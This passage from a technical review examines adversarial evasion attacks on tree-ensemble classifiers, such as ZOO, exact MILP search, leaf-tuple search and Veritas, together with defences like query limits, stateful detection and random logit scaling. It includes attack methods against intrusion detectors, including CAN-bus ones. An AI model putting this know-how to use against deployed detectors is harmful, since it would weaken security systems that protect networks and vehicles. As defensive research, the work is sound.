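| Phishing, XGBoost | 0.970 throughout | 0.920 throughout |
| Phishing, forest | 0.957 to 0.926 | 0.843 to 0.820 |
| UNSW-NB15, XGBoost | 0.964 to 0.852 | no systematic decline |

The step test appears to have used only 50 examples, which may explain why its values start lower.

Rajhans and Khawarev conclude that ZOO's failure on XGBoost is intrinsic to a piecewise-constant surface. Their tests show only that extra queries did not help on the phishing data with the probe step they used. Neither test varied that step, and the paper does not give its value. If the probe step was too short to reach a split, the estimated slope would stay at zero, and raising the number of optimisation steps from 20 to 200 would not help. A probe step ten times longer might have succeeded.

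Flatness alone also cannot explain why the results differ between models. A forest is piecewise-constant too, yet ZOO reduced its accuracy on all four datasets. ZOO also had some effect on XGBoost on UNSW-NB15, where probing more features lowered the RI by 0.112.

### A simplified version of ZOO

The attack in these tests was not quite the one Chen and colleagues designed. It estimates each slope by comparing the original input with a single probe in which the feature is higher:

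ĝᵢ = [ L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x) ] / h

A one-sided difference compares the classifier's loss at the current input with its loss at a point above it, so it can detect splits above the current value but not below it. Suppose a feature is at 0.57 and the label changes at 0.50. A probe at 0.77 returns the same score as the original input, so the estimate is zero. The original ZOO attack would also have probed 0.37 and found the split.

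The omission would be especially serious if splits often fell exactly on values that occur in the data. If an input equal to the split value follows the same branch as higher values, even the smallest decrease moves it to the other branch, while no small increase does. Square Attack moves features in both directions, so it could exploit such a split even under a tight perturbation limit.

The phishing data give some reason to take this possibility seriously. Rajhans and Khawarev describe the 48 features as having two or three values each. A two-valued feature has a standard deviation of at most half the gap between its values, so after scaling the values are at least 2 apart. A split halfway between them is at least 1 away from either value, far beyond the limit of 0.3. Square Attack's success must therefore come from splits much closer to the data or from features with more values. The paper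 mentions some features with a wide range, such as URL length, so its description is at least partly wrong, but it does not report where the splits are.

The tested version also replaces Adam with a sign step, which moves each feature up or down by a fixed amount according to the sign of its estimated slope. Rajhans and Khawarev argue that near-zero slopes turn this step into random noise. But inside a flat region the estimated slope is exactly zero, and the usual sign function returns zero, so the feature does not move.

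ZOO did change the inputs to XGBoost. Rajhans and Khawarev also computed SHAP values, which divide a prediction into contributions from each feature, and found that ZOO's changes shifted these values considerably. Unless the program adds random moves, some of the estimated slopes must have been non-zero. The attack was therefore changing features without changing the label, which could result from interactions between features as well as from flat regions.

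The paper's figures for the forest on UNSW-NB15 are also inconsistent. The RI under ZOO is 0.806 and 0.809 in its two tables, but 0.949 in the text. The paper compares 0.949 with the forest's RI of 0.679 on NF-ToN-IoT, which has only ten features, to suggest that ZOO works better with fewer features. Using 0.806 instead makes the difference less than half as large. The forest's RI was even lower on HIKARI-2021, at 0.654, although that dataset has 83 features.

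### Studies in which ZOO fooled tree models

Barletta, Caivano and Catalano (2024), in *Black-Box Adversarial ML Attacks on IDS and Multi-Domain Impact Analysis*, report the 70% loss of accuracy that the group cites in its 2025 paper. The ZOO attack behind that loss targeted a decision tree, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and an XGBoost model. In the 2025 paper, the group builds on the same procedure and warns that its probe step of 0.2 may not lead to the smallest perturbation.

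Holistic AI's software for attacking trees, *holisticai.robustness.attackers.ZooAttack*, also uses a probe step of 0.2 by default. Anyone who runs ART on a table with its default setting uses a probe step 2,000 times shorter.

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a master's thesis by Woldeyohannes, reports that ART's ZOO fooled a decision tree trained on MNIST digits 60% of the time with a "step size" of 0.1, and 70% of the time with 0.3 and with 1. "Step size" could mean the probe step or the size of each update. If it means the probe step, increasing it beyond 0.1 made little difference. The percentages are all multiples of ten, so they may come from very few images.

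In *Robustness of Tree-Based Machine Learning Algorithms Against Adversarial Examples*, Sirait and Triwinarko obtained both a complete failure and a high success rate with ART's ZOO. They trained a forest and an XGBoost model, each with 100 trees, to separate normal traffic from attacks in the ToN-IoT dataset. They tried to disguise 1,000 attack records that each model had classified correctly. They prepared the data in two ways. One used ordinal encoding, which gives each category a number, and produced 38 features, scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The other used one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own yes/no column, and produced 863 unscaled columns.

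| Model | Encoding | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Ordinal, scaled | 0% | 80% |
| Forest | Ordinal, scaled | 0% | 5% |
| XGBoost | One-hot, unscaled | 0% | 0.5% |
| Forest | One-hot, unscaled | 0% | 0% |

The paper's abstract reports only the 0% result and attributes it to the models' piecewise-constant structure. This explanation cannot be right. The task has only two classes, so the only way to change an attack record's label is to make the record look normal. The targeted and untargeted attacks therefore have the same goal and the same loss, and something else must have caused the difference between 0% and 80%.

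The targeted runs left every input unchanged, even when Sirait and Triwinarko raised η to 0.1 and allowed 100 updates. Mistakenly giving the program the record's current label as the target would have this effect, because the program would treat the unaltered input as a success and return it.

The untargeted results are more informative, although the paper gives conflicting figures for them. A later table of accuracy before the researchers applied a defence implies success rates of 95% on XGBoost and 13.5% on the forest with scaled features. Either way, ZOO greatly reduced XGBoost's accuracy.

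Sirait and Triwinarko attribute the difference between the encodings to the scale and number of the features. The query budget supports the explanation based on number. For each value of c, ZOO made up to 30 updates and probed ten coordinates per update, giving up to 300 slope estimates. That is enough to probe each of the 38 features about eight times, but it covers at most 35% of the 863 columns. A short probe of a yes/no column also leaves the model's output unchanged if the split is halfway between 0 and 1. The experiment changed the number of columns, their scale and the type of feature together, so it cannot separate these effects.

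A low budget can make ZOO fail even on a smooth model. Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi ran ZOO for ten iterations with four coordinates each, or 40 slope estimates for 78 features. It fooled a random forest on 4.8% of the network records that the forest had classified correctly, and logistic regression on none. Logistic regression has a smooth score without the flat regions that trees have, so flat regions can't explain why the attack failed on it. The attack probed at most about half of the features, and its perturbation limit was only 0.03.

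### What could reconcile the results

The studies differ in how much the input may change. Rajhans and Khawarev let each feature change by at most 0.3 standard deviations, whereas the usual form of ZOO penalises distance without a fixed limit, so it can reach splits that are further away. The studies also measure success differently. The RI averages accuracy over small and large perturbations, so it can stay high even if an attack works well near the limit.

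The size of the probe step is another likely cause. Barletta and colleagues chose a large step in 2025, but Rajhans and Khawarev don't state theirs, and neither do Sirait and Triwinarko. If Sirait and Triwinarko left it at ART's default of 0.0001, their success on XGBoost would be surprising unless many records lay on or extremely close to a split.

The two papers' results also differ on which model is easier to fool. ZOO did more damage to the forest in Rajhans and Khawarev's tests, but far more to XGBoost in Sirait and Triwinarko's. The argument that forests are easier to follow because they average many trees fits only Rajhans and Khawarev's result.

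Splits that lie exactly at data values could explain both results. XGBoost may have many such splits, while the forest may place most of its splits between data values. ART's two-sided probe would then often cross a split on XGBoost when it lowered a feature, even with a very small h. Rajhans and Khawarev's one-sided probe only raises features, so it would miss those splits.

To test this, researchers could run one-sided and two-sided probes on the same trained models, with h from 0.0001 to 0.5. They would need to record both the success rate and the share of slopes that are exactly zero. Repeating the test on forests of different sizes would show whether adding trees makes the slopes easier to estimate.

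## Attacks that work on tree ensembles

An attacker who can only send queries can get around the flat regions of a tree ensemble's score by measuring the distance to the decision boundary instead. Searching the trees' splits and leaf values directly is far faster, but it requires white-box access to the model file, which ZOO was designed to do without.

### Measuring distance instead of score

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, kept zeroth-order optimisation but changed the function it minimises. Their attack needs only labels. For a direction θ, it measures how far the original input x₀ has to move before its label changes from y₀:

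g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which the label of x₀ + λ × θ/‖θ‖ is not y₀

The attack then looks for the direction with the smallest g. The model's output jumps at the boundary, but a slight turn in direction usually changes g only slightly, because the line from x₀ meets the boundary at a nearby point.

The function g has a slope even in the earlier example where ZOO estimated both slopes as zero. There, x₁ and x₂ are both 0.43, and the label changes only when both pass 0.50. Along θ = (2, 1), x₂ passes 0.50 last, at a distance of 0.156525. Turning the direction to (2, 1.005) shortens the distance to 0.155902, so the attacker learns to turn further towards x₂. The best direction, (1, 1), reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.099.

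The function g can still jump. If the misclassified region is a small box and a line barely crosses its corner, a tiny turn makes the line miss the box, and g increases abruptly to the distance to the next misclassified region along the line.

Cheng and colleagues estimate the gradient of g along random directions u:

ĝ = [ g(θ + βu) − g(θ) ] / β × u

The attack uses a probe step β of 0.005 and averages over 20 directions. With u = (0, 1), the second entry in the example is (0.155902 − 0.156525) / 0.005, or about −0.125.

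Computing each value of g takes several queries. The attack starts from the previous distance, adjusts it in steps of 1% until the label changes, and then narrows the interval by binary search. In the example, two queries give an interval 0.0016 wide, and eight halvings reduce it to 0.000006, about 1% of the difference being measured. At ten queries per value, 20 directions take 200 queries, so a budget of 30,000 queries covers fewer than 150 updates.

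Cheng and colleagues tested the attack on boosted ensembles built with LightGBM, using MNIST and HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset with 28 features. The table gives the mean L2 distortion as the number of queries rises.

| Dataset | Short run | Medium run | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGGS | 0.346 (4,229 queries) | 0.218 (11,139) | 0.170 (29,598) |
| MNIST | 0.611 (5,125 queries) | 0.558 (11,858) | 0.551 (32,230) |

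On an MNIST neural network, the same attack still needed a distortion of 1.049 after 51,683 queries. A distortion about half as large fooled the boosted ensemble, even though it classified 98.09% of digits correctly.

The attack's main convergence guarantee does not cover trees because it requires the gradient of g to change at a limited rate, and a tree's boundary consists of flat faces that meet at corners. Cheng and colleagues also give a weaker bound that allows corners, in which the number of steps grows with d² instead of d, but a jump in g violates the conditions for that bound too.

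### Exact search through the splits

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) showed how an attacker with access to the whole model can find the smallest perturbation that changes its prediction. An ensemble's prediction depends only on which side of each split the input lies, so the attacker can replace the continuous features with a finite list of yes/no variables. The attacker can then use standard software to find the perturbation by solving a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

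Take two small trees and an original input at (0, 0). A positive total means the wrong label.

- **Tree 1:** if x₁ > 5, leaf A gives +1. Otherwise, leaf B gives +1 if x₂ > 2, and leaf C gives −1 if not.
- **Tree 2:** leaf R gives +0.5 if x₁ > 3, and leaf L gives −0.5 if not.

The original input reaches C and L, for a total of −1.5. Let p₃, p₅ and q equal 1 when x₁ ≤ 3, x₁ ≤ 5 and x₂ ≤ 2 respectively, and let each leaf's letter equal 1 when the input reaches that leaf. The program is then:

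minimise 9(1 − p₃) + 16(1 − p₅) + 4(1 − q)

subject to

p₃ ≤ p₅

A + B + C = 1 and L + R = 1

A = 1 − p₅, B ≤ 1 − q, C ≤ q and L = p₃

A + B − C − 0.5L + 0.5R > 0

The objective is the squared L2 distance. Moving x₁ past 3 adds 9, and moving it past 5 adds another 16, for a total of 25. The first constraint prevents x₁ from being both below 3 and above 5, the next two lines make the leaves consistent with the splits, and the last requires the wrong label. The solution leaves x₁ at 0 and moves x₂ just past 2, at a distance of 2.

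*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) treats this as the strongest white-box attack on tree ensembles, because the solver either finds the closest adversarial example or proves that none exists. However, the attack can be slow. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even deciding whether any input gives a positive total is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

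The proof turns 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, into a tree ensemble. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. Each variable becomes a feature that counts as true above 0.5, and each of the m clauses becomes a tree that returns +1 if the clause is true and −m if it is false. The total is m if every clause is true and at most (m − 1) − m = −1 if any clause is false. Finding an input with a positive total therefore solves the 3-SAT problem.

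The proof covers the worst case, and ensembles trained on real data may be much easier. Kantchelian and colleagues solved the program for models that tell handwritten 2s from 6s, including 1,000 boosted trees of depth 4 and a forest of 80 trees up to 22 levels deep. Across 100 images and four distance measures, these two took the smallest changes to fool of the seven models tested. The comparison somewhat favours the neural network and one other model, because the researchers attacked those with approximate methods that may have missed closer adversarial examples. But the trees were also easier to fool than the other three models, which the researchers solved exactly.

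When the solver is too slow, a faster method changes one feature at a time. It goes through each tree once and records which leaves the input could reach if a single feature changed, and what value that feature would need. Adding these effects across trees gives the best single change. ZOO's finite differences also measure the effect of changing one feature, but this method needs no probe step because it uses the known split thresholds.

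The researchers used the quick method to generate more than 11 million adversarial examples while training a new ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 6. This hardening slowed the exact solver so much that it was still searching after a day on a six-core processor. Fooling the hardened model required changing more pixels than fooling the original. However, the hardened model was easier to fool by the other three measures, since the best solutions the solver had found after an hour were smaller than those for the original model under the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), the L2 norm and the L-infinity norm.

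### Changing one leaf at a time

The leaf-tuple attack, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, also needs the full model but does not guarantee an exact answer. A leaf tuple lists the leaf that an input reaches in each tree. All inputs with the same tuple lie in one box and get the same prediction, and it is easy to calculate which point in the box is closest to the original input. The attack starts with any misclassified input and considers every valid tuple that differs from the current one in a single tree's leaf. It moves to the misclassified tuple whose box is closest to the original input, and repeats this until no such move shortens the distance.

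On the two trees above, starting from leaves A and R, the attack takes two steps:

| Step | Leaves | Total | Closest point to (0, 0) | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A, R | +1.5 | x₁ just above 5, x₂ = 0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | B, R | +1.5 | x₁ just above 3, x₂ just above 2 | 3.6 |
| 2 | B, L | +0.5 | x₁ = 0, x₂ just above 2 | 2.0 |

It cannot change Tree 2 first, because no x₁ is both above 5 and at most 3. The first step moves both features at once, which is hard for an attack that tries only nearby inputs. A label-only attack can get stuck at the starting point, because lowering x₁ slightly restores the original label and raising x₂ slightly only increases the distance.

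The leaf-tuple attack can also get stuck if two trees have to change leaves together, so Zhang and colleagues start it from 20 random points and add noise to the final answer. Each step takes little computation. On an MNIST ensemble with 200 trees per class, a step examined about 368 tuples on average, which took roughly as much computation as one ordinary prediction. The attack stopped after about 159 steps.

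Zhang and colleagues compared it with exact search and three black-box attacks. These included Sign-OPT, a 2020 successor to Cheng and colleagues' attack, and Cube, which changes a few features at random to the edge of the allowed range and keeps the change if the score improves. The table gives the mean L-infinity distortion and time per input for boosted ensembles, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

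| Attack | Access | Breast cancer, 4 trees | Fashion-MNIST, 200 trees per class | HIGGS, 300 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search | Full model | 0.222, 0.013 s | 0.013, 15 min | 0.004, 52 min |
| Leaf tuple | Full model | 0.235, 0.001 s | 0.028, 0.37 s | 0.004, 0.04 s |
| Cube | Scores | 0.530, 0.23 s | 0.038, 5.5 s | 0.005, 0.86 s |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 0.256, 0.07 s | 0.065, 1.8 s | 0.012, 0.16 s |
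| Sign-OPT | Labels | 0.258, 0.31 s | 0.155, 4.4 s | 0.009, 0.47 s |

On HIGGS, the leaf-tuple attack was about 87,000 times faster than exact search and found changes of almost the same size. Its changes were about twice the minimum size on Fashion-MNIST.

The label-only attacks ended much further from the minimum under the L2 norm. On MNIST, exact search found a mean distortion of 0.043, while Sign-OPT reached 1.20 and HopSkipJump 1.45. These distortions are around 30 times the minimum, whereas label-only attacks on image networks can nearly match white-box attacks with enough queries. The distortion of 0.551 that Cheng and colleagues found on their own MNIST ensemble may therefore also be well above the minimum.

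Exact search times can differ greatly between ensembles of the same size. Zhang and colleagues also trained a random forest of 300 trees of depth 8 on HIGGS, the same size as the boosted ensemble. Exact search took 21 seconds per input on the forest and 52 minutes on the boosted ensemble. The leaf-tuple attack took 0.01 seconds on the forest and 0.04 seconds on the boosted ensemble.

Robust training raised the leaf-tuple attack's mean L-infinity distortion on an MNIST ensemble from 0.029 to 0.290, but the attack still took about 0.23 seconds.

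### Smoothing the splits

An attacker who has the model can also build a smooth copy of it and use ordinary gradients. *FOCUS* (2019) replaced each split with a sigmoid function to find counterfactual examples, which are inputs changed so that a trained ensemble gives a different prediction. *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* (Castiglione, Ding and colleagues, 2022) used the same replacement in an attack.

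In the smoothed tree, part of the input goes each way at a split. For a split at v on a feature with standard deviation σ, the share that goes to the side above v is

sigmoid( (x − v) / (τσ) )

A leaf's weight is the product of the shares along its path, and the tree's output is the weighted sum of its leaves. Backpropagation can then compute the output's slope with respect to each feature. The temperature τ sets how gradual each split is.

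The earlier tree with one split, which scores 0.9 up to x = 0.50 and 0.2 above it, shows how τ matters. Suppose σ is 0.2 and x is 0.43, so that the true score is 0.9:

| Temperature τ | Smoothed score | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.900 | Practically zero |
| 0.1 | 0.879 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.611 | −0.85 |

The copy is accurate at the lowest temperature but almost as flat as the original, while at the highest it has a useful slope but gives the wrong score, so an input that fools it may not fool the real model. Castiglione and colleagues chose the temperature by testing several values. They usually got better results with τ = 0.1 than with 0.001, but τ = 1 worked poorly on a credit-risk dataset.

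Smoothing leaves some flat areas, so the attack adds random noise to one feature at a time. Following every path through every tree is slow, so a faster version samples a single path per tree.

Castiglione and colleagues compared the attack with two other score-based attacks, NES and GenAttack, which uses a genetic algorithm. Their data included the Adult dataset, which concerns salaries, and their forests had 100 trees of depth 4. They measured the perturbation limit in percentiles of the training data because the features had very different ranges. Accuracy fell with a limit of 20 percentiles in either direction.

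| Attack | Access | Adult, forest | Adult, XGBoost | Breast cancer, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.6% | 85.3% | 95.4% |
| Smoothed trees | Full model | 7.1% | 0.8% | 7.4% |
| NES | Scores | 7.2% | 1.0% | 10.6% |
| GenAttack | Scores | 7.6% | 0.8% | 8.1% |
| Random noise | None | 43.7% | 44.7% | 89.9% |

NES did nearly as well as the white-box attack, possibly because its random directions can move several features across their splits at once. The perturbation limit was also wide: on the Adult data, random noise alone made nearly half or more of the predictions wrong. These results show that gradient estimates can work on trees, but not how well NES would do under the tighter limits at which ZOO failed.

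The main advantage of white-box access was speed. On the forests, the smoothed-tree attack was more than 10 times faster than NES and more than 100 times faster than GenAttack, and sampling paths made it another two to eight times faster. But GenAttack was sometimes more effective. On the credit-risk data, it lowered XGBoost's accuracy to 25.4%, compared with 42.3% for the smoothed-tree attack.

### Attacking one ensemble thousands of times

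Later methods made white-box search faster still. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) introduced Veritas, which builds a set of compatible leaves one tree at a time. For each partial set, Veritas computes an upper bound on the total by adding the values of the chosen leaves to the highest value still possible in each remaining tree. It extends the set with the highest bound first.

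Suppose no feature may change by more than 4 in the example with two small trees. Leaf A is then out of reach. A set that starts with C can total at most −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so it cannot change the label. A set that starts with B can total at most 1.5, which it reaches by adding R. Veritas therefore returns an input with x₁ just above 3 and x₂ just above 2. This input is further away than the one that exact search found, because Veritas maximises the score of the wrong class within a fixed limit instead of minimising the distance. If Veritas runs out of time, its bounds are still valid, and an upper bound below zero proves that no adversarial example exists within the limit.

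In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (NeurIPS 2024), Cascioli, Devos and colleagues sped up both Veritas and exact search for attackers who target the same ensemble many times. They found that adversarial examples for one ensemble tend to change the same few features. On MNIST and a web spam dataset, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the adversarial examples.

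The method finds these features from the first few hundred attacks. For each later input, it holds all other features fixed and removes the branches that the input can no longer reach. Any adversarial example for the pruned trees also fools the full ensemble, because the input follows the same paths in both. If the pruned search finds nothing, the "mixed" version of the method searches the full ensemble, so it finds an adversarial example whenever the full search would.

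The table gives the time to attack 10,000 inputs with the full search and with the mixed method. Each ensemble had 50 trees. The XGBoost trees were 6 levels deep and the forest trees were 10 levels deep.

| Dataset | Exact search, XGBoost | Veritas, XGBoost | Veritas, forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 23.9 min → 4.7 min | 48 s → 22 s | 3.3 min → 1.2 min |
| Road safety | 10.7 min → 5.4 min | 11 s → 5 s | 40.6 min → 13.0 min |
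| Vehicle | 2.5 h → 44 min | 19.4 min → 10.0 min | 42.8 min → 38.9 min |

Across all ten datasets and three kinds of ensemble, the mixed method was about 4 times faster than the full search on average. The pruned search alone was about 9 times faster, but it missed some adversarial examples and succeeded only about 90% of the time. The gain depends on the data, and the mixed method barely helped Veritas on the vehicle forest because about a third of the pruned searches failed and had to start again on the full model.

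Cascioli and colleagues also found Veritas 25 to 60 times faster than the leaf-tuple attack on XGBoost. On MNIST, Veritas processed 10,000 inputs in 0.8 minutes, compared with 48 minutes for the leaf-tuple attack. Part of that gap may arise because the leaf-tuple attack, after finding an adversarial example, keeps reducing the distance from the original input.

Forests were harder to attack than boosted ensembles in these tests, but Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on HIGGS. Depth may explain the difference, because the forests here had deeper trees than the boosted ensembles, while Zhang and colleagues' two HIGGS models had the same depth. Exact search was so slow on the forests that the researchers used only 25 trees. In a separate test on MNIST, making the trees deeper or adding more slowed the full searches much more than the pruned ones.

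### What an attacker can do without the model

Exact search, the leaf-tuple attack, smoothing and Veritas all use the model's splits and leaf values, so their runtimes apply only to an attacker who has the model. They prove that small adversarial examples exist, but an attacker limited to queries still has to find them. Such an attacker could run these methods on a substitute model, but the resulting examples may not transfer to the target, as described earlier.

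The black-box runs in Zhang and colleagues' comparison took seconds or less because the models ran locally on 20 processor threads. The attacks used between 100 and 632 queries per step, but the paper does not give the total number of queries. Against a remote service, those queries could take far longer.

Cheng and colleagues report that their attack used at least 4,000 queries per input. Attacks can need far fewer when they have access to the model's scores. In tests by Rajhans and Khawarev, Square Attack used these scores and sharply reduced XGBoost's accuracy with 150 queries per input.

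The finding that a few features account for most adversarial examples could also help black-box attackers. The subsets that Cascioli and colleagues selected contained 17% of the features on average. An attack that probes one feature at a time would need about a sixth as many queries per pass if it probed only such a subset, but none of these studies tested ZOO this way.

*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi et al., 2025) uses a related idea in a label-only attack on tabular data. The attack ranks features by their SHAP values, then changes the most influential ones in fixed steps for up to ten iterations. The paper reports success rates above 90% with few queries per input, but its models range from classical classifiers to systems built on large language models, so the figure is not a result for tree ensembles specifically. Calculating SHAP values also requires model outputs, so a real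 attacker would have to make extra queries to rank the features or rank them using a substitute model.

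## Whether a slow attack protects a deployed model

Barletta and colleagues call the number of trees in a random forest "an inherent defense (or deterrence) tool", because ZOO takes longer against a forest with more trees. In a second paper, they argue that slow attacks, together with retraining that takes only minutes, shrink the attacker's "window of opportunity". They recommend random forests over gradient boosting because forests retrain faster. They accept that deterrence does not rule out an attack.

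### What extra trees cost each side

In the formula N × t / s, extra trees mainly raise t, the time for one query. They also slow the defender, because the detector takes time t to check each frame. If doubling the trees doubles t for both sides, the attack is no slower relative to normal use. Raising N, the number of queries the attack needs, would be a better deterrent because it would slow only the attacker.

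The extra time matters in a car because a busy CAN bus can carry thousands of frames a second. The fitted line for the forest implies that 100 trees add 1.35 seconds to the attack on one frame. If the attack called the model between 12 and 100 times per frame, as estimated earlier, one call to those trees took between 13 and 112 milliseconds. A detector that ran the same software on the same computer, one frame at a time, could check only 9 to 74 frames a second. Batching or compiled code would help the defender and an attacker with a copy of the model equally.

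The reported times are also for generating 92,270 adversarial examples, and few attackers need so many. Against a forest of 81 trees, the whole set takes about 31 hours, or 1.2 seconds per frame. Even if only one attempt in a hundred worked, an attacker would wait about two minutes on average for the first success, roughly as long as the defender needs to retrain the forest. The attacker could also prepare the frames in advance and inject them later.

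Attacks on different frames are independent, so 31 computers with copies of the model could finish the set in an hour. An attacker who has to send every query through one car cannot do this, so the slowness deters that attacker most. But in the scenario that Barletta and colleagues describe, the attacker aims to get inside the detector module itself. An attacker who succeeded might be able to copy the model and search its splits directly with a white-box method such as Veritas, which took minutes for 10,000 inputs in the tests described earlier.

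A different black-box attack may also be faster than ZOO. In *Adversarial Manipulation of CAN Bus IDS*, Barletta, Caivano and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump on the same kind of detector. Both lowered weighted accuracy by about 70%, as ZOO had done, but the attacks took very different amounts of time, and the researchers judged the Boundary Attack more suitable. They again found that a model setting can lengthen the attack. Because the defender does not choose which attack to face, the relevant time is that of the fastest attack that works.

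Retraining is a separate defence whose value depends on how well the retrained model resists the next attack. Barletta and colleagues leave measuring the attack time after retraining to future work. Rajhans and Khawarev retrained forests on examples from Square Attack, with mixed results. On the UNSW-NB15 network data, the forest's Robustness Index under Square Attack rose from 0.184 to 0.340, but its accuracy at the largest perturbation was still 7%. On the phishing data, the index fell from 0.769 to 0.720.

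### Limits, prices and detection

A service can limit queries or charge for them. The table shows how long some of the attacks described earlier would take per image, and how much they would cost, if a service allowed 1,000 queries a day and charged $1 per 1,000. The price is invented for illustration. The last attack in the table targeted ResNet-50, and the others targeted Inception-v3.

| Attack | Queries | Time at the limit | Price |
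|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, targeted bagel run | 5,120,000 | 14 years | $5,120 |
| ZOO, untargeted, maximum | 384,000 | 384 days | $384 |
| Square Attack, L2 limit of 5, mean | 1,100 | 1.1 days | $1.10 |
| Square Attack, L-infinity limit of 0.05, mean | 197 | Under a day | $0.20 |
| DPAttack, labels only, L-infinity limit of 0.05, median | 36 | Under a day | $0.04 |

A query limit low enough to stop ZOO barely slows newer attacks. With a cap of 1,000 queries per image, Javeri and colleagues measured an 87.8% success rate for the L2 version of Square Attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. Dashtbani and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries on a network of the same design and measured 97.8%. A much lower cap would stop more attacks, but it would also restrict ordinary customers. The strength of a per-account limit also depends on how well the service controls who can open accounts.

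Detection relies on most query attacks submitting many slightly different versions of one input. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* describes three approaches. One converts each query into a short numerical summary and looks for similar summaries from the same account. Blacklight compares compact fingerprints of recent queries and raises an alarm when too many match. Boundary detection looks for accounts whose queries often produce nearly equal probabilities for the top two classes, since many of an attack's queries fall near the decision boundary.

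ZOO should be easy to catch this way, because each probe differs from the current image by only 0.0001 in one pixel. Detection also works against some faster attacks. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Blacklight detected 95% to 100% of attacks made with competing label-only methods. A randomised version of their own attack was much better at avoiding detection, so the defence depends on how closely the attacker's queries resemble one another.

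Detectors that flag similar queries could also raise false alarms, because some applications normally produce similar inputs. Successive stills from a security camera look nearly identical, and a car's control units routinely repeat similar messages. These detectors offer little protection against a pure transfer attack, which may send the target only one finished input.

### Rounded, hidden and noisy scores

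Rounding the scores is an easy defence against small probes. In the earlier example, where ZOO tried to turn a picture from "cat" to "dog", the two probes returned 0.79997 and 0.80003 for "cat". A service that rounded to three decimal places would return 0.800 both times. Square Attack makes larger changes, which are more likely to move a rounded score. Hiding the scores altogether stops Square Attack, but it also takes the confidence scores away from honest users. Label-only attacks would remain possible, though untargeted ones on ordinary image networks need perhaps two or three times as many queries.

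Random noise makes finite-difference slope estimates less accurate because the calculation divides the noise by a small probe step. If the service's noise adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each loss value, a two-sided slope with h = 0.0001 has a typical error of 7. The true slope in the cat example was only −2.375. Averaging 100 repeats of each probe would reduce the error to 0.7 but would take 100 times as many queries. Noise therefore raises N, but it can also change the label. Dashtbani and colleagues found that random noise on the input lowered the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network by 0.8 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the noise's strength.

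### Random logit scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues' defence avoids that loss of accuracy. For every query, it multiplies all the logits by one random positive number m before converting them into probabilities. The ratio between two classes changes from pᵢ/pⱼ to

(pᵢ/pⱼ)ᵐ

A ratio above 1 stays above 1, so the classes keep their order. Suppose a two-class model gives probabilities of 0.667 and 0.333. With m = 0.5 the service returns 0.586 and 0.414, and with m = 3 it returns 0.889 and 0.111. An attacker who submits the same image twice could see a gap of 0.17 and then 0.78, so they cannot tell whether a small change to the image helped.

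The researchers drew m uniformly from ranges such as 0.5 to 10 and 0.5 to 1,000. They tested the wider range on an ImageNet ResNet-50, with a cap of 10,000 queries and an L-infinity perturbation limit of 0.05. Square Attack's success rate fell from 100% to 48.5%, and the bandit attack's fell from 99.6% to 27.5%. NES's success rate fell less, from 99.3% to 56.9%, but the mean number of queries for its successful attacks rose from 1,406 to 2,651. The drop may have been smaller for NES because it already averages 60 random directions per step.

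Accuracy does not change, but the scores become less reliable as measures of confidence. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy rose from 2.7% to 4.5% with the wider range. Most values of m in that range are in the hundreds, so the service returns nearly 100% confidence for almost every input, which in practice is close to returning only the label.

An attacker who knows about the defence can average the responses to repeated queries. Against a CIFAR-10 network with the narrower range, averaging ten responses at each step raised Square Attack's success rate from 40.5% to 55.5%. In a separate test with 100 responses per step, the success rate reached 74.1%, with a mean of 2,195 queries per success. The wider range gave almost the same result, 73.2%. Dashtbani and colleagues also report that raising the budget from 1,000 to 10,000 queries without averaging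 barely increased success, and suggest that this shows genuine robustness. The averaging results are evidence against that interpretation, because extra queries helped when the attack used them to cancel the randomness.

### Gradient confusion

Javeri and colleagues tried to remove that weakness with a defence that uses no randomness. Their method, gradient confusion, alters the returned probabilities so that the slopes an attacker measures point away from the true ones. If brightening some pixels reduces the lead of "cat" over the next class, the defence is designed to return scores in which the lead appears to grow.

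Let f be the true gap between the top two probabilities and f̃ the gap in the scores the service returns. The defence looks for returned probabilities ỹ that

minimise ⟨∇f, ∇f̃⟩ subject to ‖y − ỹ‖₁ ≤ 0.5

The first expression is the inner product of the two gradients, which is negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. The constraint limits the total change to the true probabilities y. The defender computes how each logit depends on the input, uses this to choose a misleading direction, and searches for probabilities that produce it. If the altered probabilities put a different class first, a final correction restores the original label.

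Javeri and colleagues tested both defences on a CIFAR-10 network with 1,000 images and at most 1,000 queries per image. They used the narrower range for random logit scaling. SignHunter estimates only the sign of each slope, and BruSLe replaces a small number of pixels.

| Attack | No defence | Random logit scaling | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, L2 | 82.7% | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| Bandit, L-infinity | 98.0% | 25.1% | 28.1% |
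| Square Attack, L2 | 87.8% | 12.8% | 4.2% |
| Square Attack, L-infinity | 99.4% | 47.3% | 30.7% |
| SignHunter, L-infinity | 99.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |
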